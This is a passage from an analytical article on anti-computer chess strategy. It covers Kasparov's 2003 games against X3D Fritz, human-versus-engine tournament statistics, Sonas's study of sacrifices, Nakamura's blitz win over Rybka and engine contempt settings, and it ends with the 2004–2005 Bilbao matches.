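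Black's last move, 5...a6, left no pawn guarding b6, because the a-pawn had guarded that square from a7 and the c-pawn had already moved to c6. Kasparov immediately pushed a pawn to c5. If Black later attacked it by pushing the b-pawn to b6, White could capture there and Black would have no pawn to recapture with. Mueller (2003) calls 5...a6 highly dubious in a move-by-move annotation of the game, *Kasparov,G (2830)*.

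The game continued 6...Nbd7 7.b4 a5. Fritz had now moved its a-pawn twice in three moves, and the pawn attacked White's pawn on b4. Exchanging pawns on a5 would have opened lines on the queenside, but Kasparov pushed his b-pawn to b5, which kept the position closed and left Black's a-pawn weak. Mueller suggests that 7...a5 may already have been the losing move "in a higher sense", because Fritz didn't evaluate the resulting position correctly.

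Fritz then pushed its e-pawn to e5, attacking White's pawn on d4. Kasparov did not capture, since 9.dxe5 Ne4 would have led to tactics. Two moves later Fritz pushed the same pawn on to e4 and closed the centre itself. When Kasparov advanced his b-pawn to b6 on move 12, the pawns stood like this:

| File | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White pawn | a2 | b6 | c5 | d4 | e3 | f2 | g2 | h2 |
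| Black pawn | a5 | b7 | c6 | d5 | e4 | f7 | g7 | h7 |

The pawns on the b- to e-files blocked each other completely. White's obvious plan was to win the pawn on a5 and then advance his own a-pawn to a6 to attack b7. Black's one useful pawn break was to push the f-pawn to f5 and then f4, attacking White's pawn on e3. The g-pawn could support it. This attack could have become dangerous because most of White's pieces were on the queenside.

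Fritz never tried it. On move 14 it set a trap by moving its bishop from e7 to d6. If White's c-pawn took the bishop, a Black knight could take the pawn on b6 and win White's queen. Kasparov instead defended b6 with a rook, Fritz moved the bishop back to e7, and Kasparov captured the pawn on a5. According to Dawn's *Kasparov outwits computer* (2003), a Reuters report, he had a winning position after these 16 moves. Mueller was surprised that Fritz's score didn't show a large disadvantage.

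Fritz moved its pieces back and forth for the rest of the game. The table shows where six of those pieces went, starting from the position after Black's 15th move.

| Black piece | Squares, with the number of the move that took it there |
|---|---|
| Queen | d8, d7 (17), e6 (18), h6 (20), g6 (32), e6 (39), d7 (43) |
| King | g8, h8 (33), g8 (36), h8 (44) |
| Knight from g8 | f6, d7 (19), f6 (22), e8 (35), f6 (40) |
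| Knight from b8 | d7, b8 (16), d7 (25), f8 (26), g6 (27), e7 (28) |
| Bishop from c8 | c8, e6 (23), d7 (34), c8 (37), b7 (41) |
| Bishop from f8 | e7, h4 (21), g5 (31), h6 (38) |

Some of these moves had a purpose. The queen on h6 and the bishop on h4 together threatened the pawn on e3, and Kasparov had to defend it. But in the 34 moves Fritz made after closing the centre on move 10, it moved a pawn only once, to capture on a6. Its f-, g- and h-pawns never left their starting squares.

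Mueller said Black should have prepared or played the push to f5 on moves 14, 18 and 21. He wondered whether the programmers had forbidden Fritz to weaken the pawns in front of its king. An ordinary king-safety penalty could have discouraged the push without a ban, because it would lower the score as soon as the f-pawn moved. From move 18, Black needed a knight move, two pawn pushes and a capture on e3, seven plies in all, just to open a line. Fritz could certainly search seven plies, but the attack would only have been starting at that point.

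Kasparov prepared slowly before advancing his a-pawn. He brought his bishop to b4 and his queen back to d1, and walked his king from the centre to b2, where his own pawns sheltered it. He then pushed the a-pawn, which reached a6 on move 29. The sequence from the bishop move to this push lasted 25 plies. Fritz captured the pawn, which levelled the material but left no enemy pawn in the way of Kasparov's b-pawn. Kasparov moved his knights to a5 and b4 to attack the pawns on a6 and c6, and he regained the pawn on move 43.

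Fritz's operators resigned on their own judgement after 45.Rb3. Kasparov was only one pawn ahead, and ChessBase reports that Fritz scored the position at only about a pawn and a half in White's favour. But the operators could see that Kasparov would double his rooks on the a-file and break in, and they wanted to end what ChessBase calls a humiliating experience. In ChessBase's sample line, the plan takes 16 plies and ends with all the rooks off the board and the b-pawn still two moves from queening.

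### Keres had won with Black

Fritz's opening moves alone do not explain the loss. The Estonian grandmaster Paul Keres played the same moves with Black against the American Samuel Reshevsky at the 1948 world championship tournament, and won. The moves were played in a different order in the two games, but the position after 11 moves was identical, including the pawns on a5 and e4.

Reshevsky then moved a bishop to e2 before pushing his pawn to b6, and Keres used the extra move to push his h-pawn to h5. The h-pawn was the only pawn on a different square than in Fritz's game. The Washington Times (2003) compares the two games and explains that Keres saw at once that he would eventually lose his a-pawn and had to find play on the other wing.

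Keres moved his h-pawn again on move 17. By then Reshevsky had decided to take a different pawn, with a knight on e4. This won material but opened the e-file, where Keres's rooks could attack the weak pawn on e3. By move 36 Keres was still a pawn down but had the better position. The newspaper remarks that an engine would have rated White's extra pawn highly. Keres pushed his f-pawn to f5 on move 40, and his queen and rook eventually got in through the open kingside lines. He won after 63 moves.

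So 5...a6 and 7...a5 did not lose the game by themselves. They were risky moves that a strong player could justify with a quick counterattack, but Fritz could not. Whether they came from its opening book or its own search, they led to a position that needed a plan, and neither Fritz's evaluation nor its search supplied one. If they came from the book, the team that prepared it is partly to blame, because a line that is sound for Keres can still be a poor choice for an engine.

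Keres's win doesn't prove that Black's position was good. Reshevsky missed a draw as late as move 47, when he could have given up a rook on c6 and then forced perpetual check. Kasparov also played the White side better than Reshevsky had. He pushed the pawn to b6 a move earlier, left the pawn on e4 alone, and opened no line that Black's rooks could use. Even the right plan might not have saved Black against him. ChessBase says only that the game would have been an interesting battle if Fritz had advanced its f- and g-pawns.

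### The team's answer in game 4

For the last game, Fritz's team looked for a position in which nothing like this could happen. They had it open with 1.d4, although engines usually played 1.e4 against people, and aimed for a line with open files and no blocked pawns. Greengard (2003) points out in *X3D Fritz* that this choice was flawed because Kasparov knew the line very well. He had played it with both colours against top opponents, and in 2001 he had beaten Kramnik from this position in a five-minute game by sacrificing his queen.

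Kasparov thought for a long time at the point where he had made that sacrifice before, and decided that repeating it against Fritz would be close to suicide. He recaptured with a pawn instead. Fritz had been replying instantly from its opening book, but on move 17 it stopped to calculate an obvious capture. Kasparov was relieved, because the pause meant that the engine was out of its book while he was still in a position he had analysed.

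On the next move Fritz exchanged a bishop for a knight and headed for an equal ending. Keeping more pieces on would have given it better chances against a human opponent. But Greengard explains that Fritz would simplify even if a complicated alternative scored only 0.01 lower. The game was drawn after 27 moves, and the match finished 2–2.

### Could the players study the engine beforehand?

Kasparov had very little information about Deep Blue before the 1997 match. IBM had prepared the machine in secret since their first match, adding new chips and having the grandmaster Joel Benjamin work full-time on its chess knowledge. Only a smaller version had played public exhibition games. According to *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, IBM's team also altered the machine between games, so what he learned from one game might not apply to the next. He later challenged IBM to another match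 and asked to see the records of ten Deep Blue games in advance, but IBM never played him again.

The Chessprogramming wiki describes Kramnik's conditions in 2002 as a concession after Kasparov had had to face an almost unknown opponent. ChessBase, which sold Fritz, had to freeze Fritz's code several months before the match, and Kramnik received a copy to practise with. According to Friedel (2021), Kramnik spent a week playing against it in the German town of Weiskirchen. If a game lasted more than 56 moves, he could also adjourn it overnight and analyse the position with his copy.

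In 2003 Kasparov was somewhere in between. FFriedel's 2002 forum post *Men vs. Machines* and the Reuters report on X3D Fritz confirm that Deep Junior and Fritz were both commercial products, so anyone could buy a version and look for positions it played badly. But a version on sale was not necessarily identical to the one in the match, and the openings the team had prepared remained secret.

The match scores don't show that studying the engine beforehand helped. Kasparov won one match and lost the other against Deep Blue, which he could not study properly, while all three matches against commercial engines, which the players could study, were tied. The engines and the players' form differed too much between matches for a fair comparison. Kramnik's games give a little more evidence that preparation helped. He could learn from his copy of Fritz which positions it misjudged, and he got such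 positions in games 2 and 3. Despite this practice, he still forgot why he had rejected a move and chose a beautiful sacrifice over a safe advantage.

Studying the wrong engine could hurt a player. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had refused to believe in 1997 that Deep Blue could play much better than the programs on sale. His team entered positions from the second game into their own computers to see whether the computers would choose the same moves. Kasparov's blunder in the last game, pushing a pawn to h6, may have had the same cause. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Deep Blue's designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, suggested in his 2002 book that Kasparov played the move on purpose. The programs Kasparov knew could not follow up the knight sacrifice properly, and if Hsu was right, Kasparov expected Deep Blue to fail in the same way.

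## How much did the strategy improve human results?

Kasparov and Kramnik's five matches came to only 30 games, but two series of team events give larger totals. In the Harvard Cup, held six times between 1989 and 1995, leading American grandmasters played a team of engines, with 25 minutes a side for the whole game. The last column of the table gives the average rating lead that would produce the humans' share of the points under the Elo formula.

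| Harvard Cup | Humans–engines | Human share | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 13½–2½ | 84.4% | 293 |
| 1991 | 12–4 | 75.0% | 191 |
| 1992 | 18–7 | 72.0% | 164 |
| 1993 | 27–9 | 75.0% | 191 |
| 1994 | 29½–18½ | 61.5% | 81 |
| 1995 | 23½–12½ | 65.3% | 110 |

The Christian Science Monitor's *Computers Move Closer To Checkmating Humans* (1995) gives the engines 9% of the points at the 1989 Harvard Cup, which would be 1½ out of 16. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Harvard Cup 1989* page lists every game, and the engines' scores there add up to 2½. For the last Harvard Cup, co-producer Chabris posted all 36 results in *Humans win Sixth Harvard Cup, 23.5-12.5* (1995), and they match his total.

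The AEGON tournaments in The Hague, which van der Wiel won twice, ran every year from 1986 to 1997 and were larger.

| AEGON | Humans–engines | Human share | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 57–23 | 71.3% | 158 |
| 1990 | 47–37 | 56.0% | 42 |
| 1992 | 84–60 | 58.3% | 58 |
| 1993 | 93½–98½ | 48.7% | −9 |
| 1994 | 114–114 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 1995 | 132–155 | 46.0% | −28 |
| 1996 | 137½–162½ | 45.8% | −29 |
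| 1997 | 148½–151½ | 49.5% | −3 |

The official result for 1989 was 57½–23, half a point more than 80 games can produce. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Aegon 1989* page explains why. Equipment failed before HiTech could play Bert Kieboom, so the organisers gave Kieboom the win. HiTech then drew an extra game against another opponent, and the organisers added the half point to HiTech's score but left the opponent's unchanged. The score in the games actually played was 57–23. The 1995 total is one point short of the 288 scheduled games, which hardly affects the percentage.

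### Why the totals don't measure the strategy

The human share fell in both series, but this shows only that the engines caught up. The totals can't show how much the strategy helped, because they would look the same whether it added 50 rating points to everyone who played or added nothing and the players were 50 points stronger.

Humans did better in the Harvard Cup than at AEGON in every year for which both totals are known, probably because the Harvard Cup team consisted of grandmasters, while the AEGON fields were mixed. This was despite the Harvard Cup's 25-minute limit, since short games were expected to favour the engines. Readers of *Sixth Harvard Cup UPDATE* (Chabris, 1995) complained about the limit, and one preferred AEGON, where each side had two hours. The Dutch magazine Computable counted about twenty grandmasters and masters among AEGON's fifty human players in 1996. In the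 early years, most of the AEGON field were local players and anti-computer specialists.

The engines also changed every year. The Harvard Cup engines ran on 90 MHz Pentiums in 1994 and 133 MHz Pentium Pros in 1995, but the human share of the score rose by four percentage points. Some readers argued that older software ran hardly any faster on the new chips. With only 36 to 48 games a year, a change that small could also easily be due to chance.

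The totals also include points that people won by ignoring the usual advice. Hartston gives a game from AEGON 1993 in which Munninghoff, playing White, opened 1.d4 f5 2.g4 against the Saitek Risc. The pawn sacrifice led to the wild tactics that people were told to avoid, and by move nine White seemed to be in trouble. He gave up more material to cramp Black's position, the engine moved its queen aimlessly, and he won in 31 moves. The engines won the 1993 event 98½–93½, their first overall win at AEGON, but nobody recorded how many of the 192 games followed an anti-computer plan.

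### Were there real specialists?

Several people made perfect scores at AEGON, including van der Wiel in 1991, David Bronstein in 1992, Yasser Seirawan in 1996 and Yona Kosashvili in 1997. A large field will produce some perfect scores by luck, so they don't prove a special skill. A player with a 65% chance of winning each game has a 7.5% chance of winning six in a row. With ten such players, the chance that at least one does it is about 54%.

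The winners' later results are a fairer test. Fred van der Vliet, Martin Voorn and Lex Jongsma won the first three AEGON tournaments, from 1986 to 1988, with a combined 18 points from 19 games. All three played again in 1989. Van der Vliet scored 5 out of 5, Jongsma 4 and Voorn 3, for a total of 12 out of 15, or 80%. The other humans scored about 70%. The winners' lead was much smaller than their earlier scores suggested. With only 15 games, it could be luck, or they may have been better players than the rest.

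Bronstein's record is harder to explain by luck. After his perfect score in 1992, he shared first place in 1993 with 5½ points, and *AEGON Tournament* (Maeser, 1994) lists him with 5 in 1994. He scored 10½ points from 12 games over those last two years, while the average human scored about half the available points. But Bronstein had drawn a world championship match in 1951, and a player of his strength should have scored well above average with any style.

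Joel Benjamin, who later worked on Deep Blue, won the Harvard Cup in 1993, 1994 and 1995. He scored 16 points from 20 games, or 80%, while his teammates scored 64 from 100, a difference of about 140 Elo points. Some of that difference is due to luck, because it compares the winner with the people he finished ahead of.

An engine's results over six games can be misleading. WChess scored 5 out of 6 in the 1994 Harvard Cup without losing a game. Shortly before the next event, a reader replying to Chabris insisted that a single game might be a fluke but six games were not. WChess then scored 1½ out of 6, and its performance rating, the rating at which a player would be expected to get that score, fell from 2895 to 2358.

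### Sonas's study of sacrifices

Identifying anti-computer specialists from their results requires a prediction of what they should have scored. Jeff Sonas, a chess statistician, used ratings to make these predictions and looked for a trait that the over- and underperformers had in common. In August 2003 he and Stefan Fischl noticed one in discussions on a chess message board. Sonas reported the result that November, just before Kasparov's match with X3D Fritz.

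Sonas (2003), in *How (not) to play chess against computers*, measured aggression by "sacrifice percentage", which is how often a player gives up material and goes on to win in games against people rated within 100 points of them. Grandmasters average about 10% or 11%. He plotted this figure for 30 players against how well they did against engines, compared with what their ratings predicted.

| Players | Sacrifice percentage | Results against engines |
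|---|---|---|
| Seirawan, van der Wiel, Benjamin | about 7–9% | considerably better than their ratings predicted |
| Kasparov, Judit Polgar, Alexander Shabalov | at least twice as high | at least 200 points below their ratings |

Sonas advised grandmasters to resist the urge to sacrifice pieces and win spectacularly. Kramnik sacrificed a knight in the sixth game against Deep Fritz and lost, which is the kind of result Sonas had in mind.

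Sonas's study supports one part of the anti-computer strategy, avoiding tactics that the engine can calculate. It doesn't test whether closed positions helped. Sonas measured style in games against people, so a player's sacrifice percentage doesn't show how they played against engines. For example, Kasparov counts as an attacker by his sacrifice percentage, but he deliberately used an anti-computer strategy in his 1997 match, which he lost.

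Another weakness of the percentage is that it counts only sacrifices that won. Someone who draws most games will have a low percentage whether or not they like to sacrifice, so a low percentage may partly reflect being hard to beat rather than being cautious.

It is also unclear how much of the 200-point shortfall is due to style. In an earlier article, *Computers vs computers and humans*, Sonas (2003) found that engines do better than expected against players rated above 2600, and increasingly so as the players get stronger. Top players such as Kasparov, then the highest-rated in the world, would therefore fall short of their predicted scores even if they never sacrificed anything.

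Two results from that article show how opponents' ratings affect a performance rating. The engine Shredder scored 8½ out of 10 in each of two tournaments in Argentina. In the stronger one, its opponents averaged 2445 and its performance rating was about 2740. In the other, its opponents averaged 120 points less, so its performance rating was 2620.

Chrilly Donninger, who had a doctorate in mathematical statistics and wrote the engine Brutus, replied to Sonas within days in *Does Kasparov play 2800 Elo against a computer?* (Donninger, 2003). He blamed the rating model, which underestimates the weaker side's chances when the ratings are far apart, so a much stronger human will look worse against engines than he is. Donninger accepted that some specialists played far better against engines than against people, but he gave no names or figures.

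Kasparov also played many of his engine games in long matches. In *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, Sonas (2003) found that engines did better as a match went on but not as a tournament went on, and thought the human players were getting tired. Benjamin and van der Wiel made their best-known scores in tournaments. The *Computer Chess History Pages* of CSVN, the Dutch computer chess federation that ran AEGON, mention that Sonas used its collected results for his rating calculations. Those scores are therefore probably part of his evidence, so his study is not an independent check on what the AEGON winners achieved.

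### The result for openings

Sonas also looked for openings that had favoured either people or engines in games between them over the previous five years. He found that people did well in the Sicilian and the King's Indian, which are considered tactical, and badly in the French Defence and the Ruy Lopez, which are considered positional. This was the reverse of what the usual advice implied. He said there might be too few games to show the true pattern, but the evidence didn't remotely support the conventional view.

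This is evidence against choosing an opening by its reputation, but weaker evidence against locking the pawns. The King's Indian is called tactical because both sides often attack the enemy king, but in many of its main lines the centre is completely locked first. The Ruy Lopez includes Kramnik's Berlin Defence as well as lines in which the centre opens early. A better test would sort the games by whether the pawns were locked on, say, move 20. Sonas also thought a better distinction than tactical and positional was needed.

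### Did the best players learn faster than the engines improved?

If people were learning to exploit the engines, engines should have gained less against people than against each other, and Sonas found that they had. He estimated from the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which is based mostly on games between engines, that engines gained 70 points a year, 40 from better hardware and 30 from better software. In the second part of his series for ChessBase, he calculated that the leading engines had gained only about 30 points a year in 742 games against rated humans over fifteen years.

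Engines had recently made no gains against the strongest players. Players in the world's top 200 but rated below 2700 still scored 35% to 40% against them, as they had a few years earlier. In *Man vs Machine*, the first article in the same series, Sonas counted seven events in a row in which players rated 2700 or more tied with an engine. He concluded that the best humans were improving as fast as the engines.

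Anti-computer play could explain this, but Sonas also gave a reason that doesn't depend on people learning to play against engines. An engine that searches 17 plies has a big advantage over one that searches 15, because it searches everything the other does and more. A human doesn't calculate nearly that far ahead, so the extra two plies matter less against a human opponent. Games between engines would then exaggerate how much stronger an engine had become against people.

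The SSDF set the level of its rating list using 337 tournament games against Swedish players from 1987 to 1991. By 2000 the best engines were doing worse against people than the list implied, and the SSDF lowered every rating by 100 points. Its chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, named a "human learning effect" as one possible cause. He also suggested that Swedish and international ratings might differ, or that games between engines might spread the ratings too far apart, and said the SSDF did not know which explanation was right.

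### How large was the gain?

Donninger's reply to Sonas suggests how many games it would take to measure the strategy's effect. He put the error in a rating at about 10 points either way after 1,000 games, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of games. It is therefore about 130 points after six games and about 70 after 20. Someone who had played every round of every AEGON tournament would have had 72 games and an error of 37 points.

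The most direct test would have one player face the same engines with and without the strategy. The player would need about 320 games in each style to detect a gain of 50 rating points with reasonable confidence. Nobody ran such a test, and the engines would have been out of date before it finished.

Ratings can't replace the test either, because anti-computer play has already lowered any engine rating that comes from games against people. If everyone used the strategy equally well, nobody would score better than the ratings predicted, however much the strategy helped. A comparison like Sonas's can only show that some people gained more than others.

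The tournament totals and Sonas's study therefore don't give a rating gain for the strategy, and the two closest published figures measure other things. The SSDF's 100-point correction would be the average gain from all human learning over about nine years, if learning were the only cause. Sonas (2003), forecasting the match with X3D Fritz in *Putting his money where his stats are*, took 45 points off Kasparov's rating for his aggressive style. He called the number subjective, and it was far less than the 200 or more points that Kasparov's past results suggested. Both figures are compatible with a gain of a few dozen points for a typical grandmaster, and also with no gain.

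## How did Nakamura beat Rybka in 2008?

A few dozen more rating points would have made little difference to the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura against Rybka, the strongest engine of 2008. In *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match*, Kaufman (2008) estimated that Rybka 3, released that year, would perform at 3000 to 3100 against the best human players. Kaufman was on Rybka's team, but he based the estimate partly on its results against grandmasters. *GM Speelman (2491)* (Chess Daily News, 2008) lists Nakamura's rating that January as 2670. With these ratings, the Elo formula gives Nakamura 8% to 13% of the points, and another 50 rating points would add only two to four percentage points.

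Nakamura nevertheless beat Rybka in a 271-move game on the Internet Chess Club, with three minutes a side and no increment (time added after each move). He may have faced an earlier version or a slower machine than the one Kaufman rated. But fast games were expected to favour engines, so the gap was probably no smaller than these figures suggest.

### Locking the pawns and giving up the exchanges

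The game began with the Grob, a weak opening in which White pushes the g-pawn two squares on the first move. In *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Copeland recommends replying with a pawn to e5 and then attacking White's g-pawn with the h-pawn. Nakamura, playing Black, did not try to punish the opening. He let Rybka keep gaining space with its pawns until they were completely blocked.

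Nakamura then gave up the exchange with each of his rooks, which put Rybka four points ahead on Shannon's values. The extra material was worth little behind the locked pawns. Neither side could make progress, and the game was heading for a draw under the fifty-move rule. Rybka avoided the draw with a pawn break, which Copeland calls a serious error. It could still have set up a fortress and drawn, but it was very short of time and missed the chance. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops instead of queens, and checkmated Rybka.

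### Why did Rybka refuse the draw?

A similar game from the same year shows how an engine's scores change during this process. Pablo Restrepo, a Colombian player who specialised in blocking positions against engines, posted a five-minute game against HIARCS 12 in the TalkChess thread *Father very fanny again! :-)*. Playing Black, Restrepo locked the pawns and twice left a rook where a knight could take it.

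| Stage of the game | HIARCS's score |
|---|---|
| Pawns almost locked, moves 43–75 | about +1.7 |
| After winning the first exchange, move 78 | +3.1 |
| After winning the second exchange, move 96 | +4.7 |
| Moving pieces back and forth, moves 99–146 | about +4.6 |
| Pawn push to c4, move 149 | +3.0 |

The last pawn move before the long shuffle was on move 99, so Restrepo could claim a draw after White's 149th move unless HIARCS moved a pawn or captured something first. Of its eight pawns, only the c-pawn and the g-pawn could move, and pushing either would lose a pawn. HIARCS could also capture a pawn with its bishop, but it would lose the bishop. It pushed the c-pawn on the last possible move, and Restrepo took it.

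HIARCS compared a draw, which it scored as zero, with a pawn break, which it scored as +3.00. Suppose, as an invented example, that an accurate score after the break was −1.00, because White had lost a pawn and its extra material was still useless. HIARCS's score would then be four points too high, the full value of two exchanges. The table also includes an engine with a contempt setting of 50, which makes it score a draw as half a pawn worse than equal.

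| Evaluation | Score of the draw | Score of the pawn break | Engine's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, no contempt | 0.00 | −1.00 | draw |
| Accurate, contempt 50 | −0.50 | −1.00 | draw |
| Inflated, no contempt | 0.00 | +3.00 | pawn break |
| Inflated, contempt 50 | −0.50 | +3.00 | pawn break |

More generally, if *v* is the accurate score after the break, *m* the amount by which the engine overestimates it, and *c* the contempt, the engine avoids the draw whenever

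$$v + m > -c, \quad\text{or}\quad v > -(m + c)$$

With *m* = 4 and *c* = 0.5, the engine will accept any position up to four and a half pawns worse than a draw. The inflated material score accounts for four of those pawns, so Rybka could have made its mistake without any contempt setting.

The inflated score does no harm by itself, because an engine can move its pieces back and forth at +4.6 for as long as the rules allow. But the fifty-move rule eventually forces it to accept a draw or make a capture or pawn move, and the inflated score makes it avoid the draw. The engine also prepares badly for the pawn push. HIARCS's score did not start to fall until move 147, so before then it had no reason to put its pieces where they would support one.

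This also helps to explain why giving up the exchanges was useful. Pushing the c-pawn lowered HIARCS's score by about 1.6 points. The same drop before Restrepo gave up the exchanges would have taken the score from +1.7 to about +0.1, barely better than a draw. After winning two exchanges, the engine could lose a pawn and still evaluate its position as well ahead.

### Contempt

Programmers usually had good reasons for making an engine avoid draws. *Add experimental contempt factor* (Costalba, 2012) introduced a setting for this in Stockfish, for use against weaker opponents.

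Don Dailey, who wrote the engine Komodo, tested contempt against a version of Komodo about 270 Elo points weaker and reported the results in the TalkChess forum thread *The importance of contempt*. The stronger version scored 83.7% with no contempt and 85.7% with a contempt of 30, a gain of about 30 rating points, based on roughly 6,800 games at each setting. Against an equal opponent, even a contempt of 10 lowered performance by about five points. Dailey suggested a contempt of 1 for every 10 points of rating difference, which would be 33 to 43 for Rybka against Nakamura.

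Hyatt replied that an engine can easily avoid a draw, but may lose the game by doing so. Some positions are drawn however well the stronger side plays, while in others the stronger side can accept a slight disadvantage and still hope to outplay its opponent. He had not found a reliable way for Crafty to distinguish them. He thought positions with locked pawns were particularly hard, because the engine might make a pawn break to avoid the draw when its opponent was better placed to use the open lines. Rybka had lost to Nakamura by making such a break.

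This could happen in games between engines too. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Contempt Factor* warns that avoiding fifty-move draws can be dangerous for the stronger program, and gives a game between HIARCS and Alaric as an example. Rybka itself had lost a game this way to the engine Zappa during a 2007 match in Mexico City. Doggers, who was standing next to the board, reports in *What a way to win* that Rybka's operator offered a draw around move 100. Zappa had a fortress but no winning chances of its own. Its operator still declined, because he knew that Rybka would soon give up a pawn to avoid the fifty-move rule. Rybka did so and eventually lost. People in computer chess therefore knew about this weakness before Nakamura's game.

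### What did the short time limit contribute?

With three minutes for 271 moves, each side had an average of two-thirds of a second per move. A human can keep up this pace only in a position where most moves need no thought. The Internet Chess Club also let players enter a move before the opponent had replied, which was safe when no reply could do any harm. An engine had to search at least briefly before every move.

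In Restrepo's games, HIARCS searched 13 or 14 plies in the opening, when it often spent ten seconds or more on a move. During the long shuffle it spent less than half a second, and many of its searches stopped at between 4 and 12 plies. On move 164 it pushed its g-pawn after a nine-ply search, although it had 35 moves left before the fifty-move rule required a pawn move or capture. It lost a second pawn as a result, and its score fell from +2.98 to +0.70 in four moves. HIARCS ran out of time on move 211, with its own score still at about +2.7.

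Restrepo beat Fritz 11 on time in a three-minute game, without needing a mistake on the board. From move 37 to move 133, he only moved his king between g1 and h2. Another poster analysed the final position with Fritz 11 and found Black, the engine's side, about two and a half pawns ahead. He argued that Restrepo's nearly instant moves were possible only with moves entered in advance or extra time on the clock, and that this was an unfair advantage. Nakamura's win was more convincing because it ended in mate, although time trouble also contributed.

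The short time limit does not explain the false score. In 2004 the American chess master and science writer Dana Mackenzie played Black against Fritz 7 at 40 moves in ten minutes. He blundered away two exchanges and would have expected to lose against a person. Fritz could have opened a file by pushing its queenside pawns in the right order, but it exchanged a useful bishop for a knight and then pushed the a-pawn first, which let Mackenzie lock the queenside. Fritz then lost its chance to open the kingside, and by move 45 the position was completely blocked.

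Fritz made 48 aimless moves and then pushed a pawn to b3 on move 94. After 47 more, it pushed a pawn to d5, and after another fifty it accepted a draw on move 192. Like Rybka, Fritz avoided the draw twice, but neither pawn move opened the position in Black's favour, so avoiding the draw did no harm. Draw avoidance loses a game only if the available pawn moves are bad enough and the opponent can exploit them.

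Mackenzie had set Fritz 7 to a reduced strength of 2400, which may explain some of its play. He later gave Fritz 9, at full strength, the position reached after about 136 moves. After fifteen minutes, it still scored White 2.6 pawns ahead. White's one way to try to win was to give up a rook for a knight on b4, but Mackenzie thought Black could defend. If he was right, the extra time had not corrected the score. Extra time would probably have helped Rybka much more after its pawn break, when it needed to find the fortress.

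### How many attempts failed?

Copeland, who watched these online games live, remembers Nakamura and the grandmaster Alexander Rustemov barely managing to draw by closing the position. They found better methods by trial and error, and the engine kept repeating its earlier strategic mistakes. Copeland admits his memory is a little shaky, and he doesn't say how many games they lost.

The only other estimate comes from an anonymous reader's comment on a 2007 match report, Polgar's *Rybka*. The reader wrote that Nakamura usually drew with fast engines after 150 to 200 moves of shuffling, and lost 99 times out of 100 when he played openly. The comment mocked Nakamura for boasting about his chances against Rybka, and the figure of 99 out of 100 was probably an exaggeration. That figure also refers to open games, so it is not a failure rate for the blocking strategy.

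Nakamura had a reason to keep trying even if he rarely won, because each draw raised his rating. A spectator of similar games put his online rating at about 3300 and the engine's at about 3600. At that gap, the weaker side's expected score under the Elo formula is 0.15 points per game, so he could have lost seven games out of ten and drawn the other three without his rating falling. His strategy mainly aimed for draws, and a win like the one in 2008 was a bonus.

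### Milov's match with odds

In September 2008, Rybka 3 played eight slower games against Vadim Milov, a grandmaster rated 2705. Each side had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Milov won 4½–3½, but Rybka gave him material odds in six of the games. In the exchange-odds games, Rybka started without a rook and Milov without a knight.

| Odds | Games | Milov's score |
|---|---|---|
| Milov had White, no material odds | 2 | ½ |
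| Milov had White, Rybka had no f-pawn | 2 | 1½ |
| Rybka had White and gave the exchange | 4 | 2½ |

Milov's win in the second pawn-odds game was the clearest success for closed play. The pawns locked early, and he calmly prepared an attack on the kingside, where he had the extra pawn. Kaufman reports that Rybka made only delaying moves until it was too late for counterplay. Each side had more than an hour and a half, so Rybka's loss could not have been due to the short searches of a three-minute game.

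This time, though, the way Rybka valued draws may have been part of the problem. It used a contempt of 50 in every game, but Kaufman noticed that when it was behind in material it often tried to close the position to make a draw more likely. He estimated both handicaps at about 1.5 pawns. If Rybka scored its position at −1.5 and a draw at −0.5, the draw was still a whole pawn better. Only a contempt above 150 would have made the draw score worse. Closed positions were also the kind Rybka played worst. Kaufman later thought he should have set the contempt higher, but he wasn't sure it would have changed anything.

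The match result does not show that Milov gained from anti-computer play. Kaufman had expected him to win the pawn-odds games by about the margin he did. Milov lost one of the two games without material odds and drew the other, holding a simple ending a pawn down, with no locked centre. Chessgames' *Rybka (Computer)* records that he spent most of the last 22 moves of that draw moving his bishop between g7 and h8.

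Milov thought he could compete without material odds if he had White in every game, a copy of the program and a month to prepare. Kaufman doubted that any human could score more than about 30% on those terms. He also wrote that Rybka 3 handled blocked positions much better than earlier versions, and that the team needed to do more to avoid them.

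## Why did the strategy stop working?

In 2003, Kasparov tied with both Deep Junior and X3D Fritz. From 2004 to 2006, engines won match after match on even terms, and by 2008 organisers were giving grandmasters like Milov a material head start.

| Event | Humans–engines | Human wins | Draws | Human losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilbao team match, October 2004 | 3½–8½ | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Jakarta team match, January 2005 | 1½–14½ | 0 | 3 | 13 |
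| Adams–Hydra, June 2005 | ½–5½ | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Bilbao team match, November 2005 | 4–8 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2006 | 2–4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In Bilbao, three grandmasters played four games each against three engines, whose individual scores add up to the totals in the table. In 2004, Hydra and Fritz each scored 3½ and Deep Junior scored 1½. In 2005, Hydra and Junior each scored 3 (Zawya, 2005) and Fritz scored 2. The result from Jakarta, where four of Indonesia's best players faced four engines, comes from *The Year 2005 in Review*.

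### The last win under tournament conditions

Humans won two of these 52 games. In 2004, Sergey Karjakin, who was 14 and the lowest-rated grandmaster in Bilbao, beat Deep Junior. On 21 November 2005, Ruslan Ponomariov, a former FIDE world champion, beat Fritz. *How computers changed the world of chess* (Kelemen, 2025) calls this the last human win over an engine under regular competitive conditions. It would be safer to call it the last known win, since minor events are poorly documented.

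Ponomariov won more because of the horizon effect than because of any plan. Fritz gave up a pawn on move 6 for quicker development. The arbiter, David Levy, thought that extra development doesn't make up for a pawn in this kind of position. Ponomariov was close to winning when he pushed a pawn to g4 to attack Fritz's queen. Levy (2005), in *Bilbao*, describes him freezing with his hand on the pawn because he had forgotten that Fritz could capture it *en passant*. He wanted to resign but played on.

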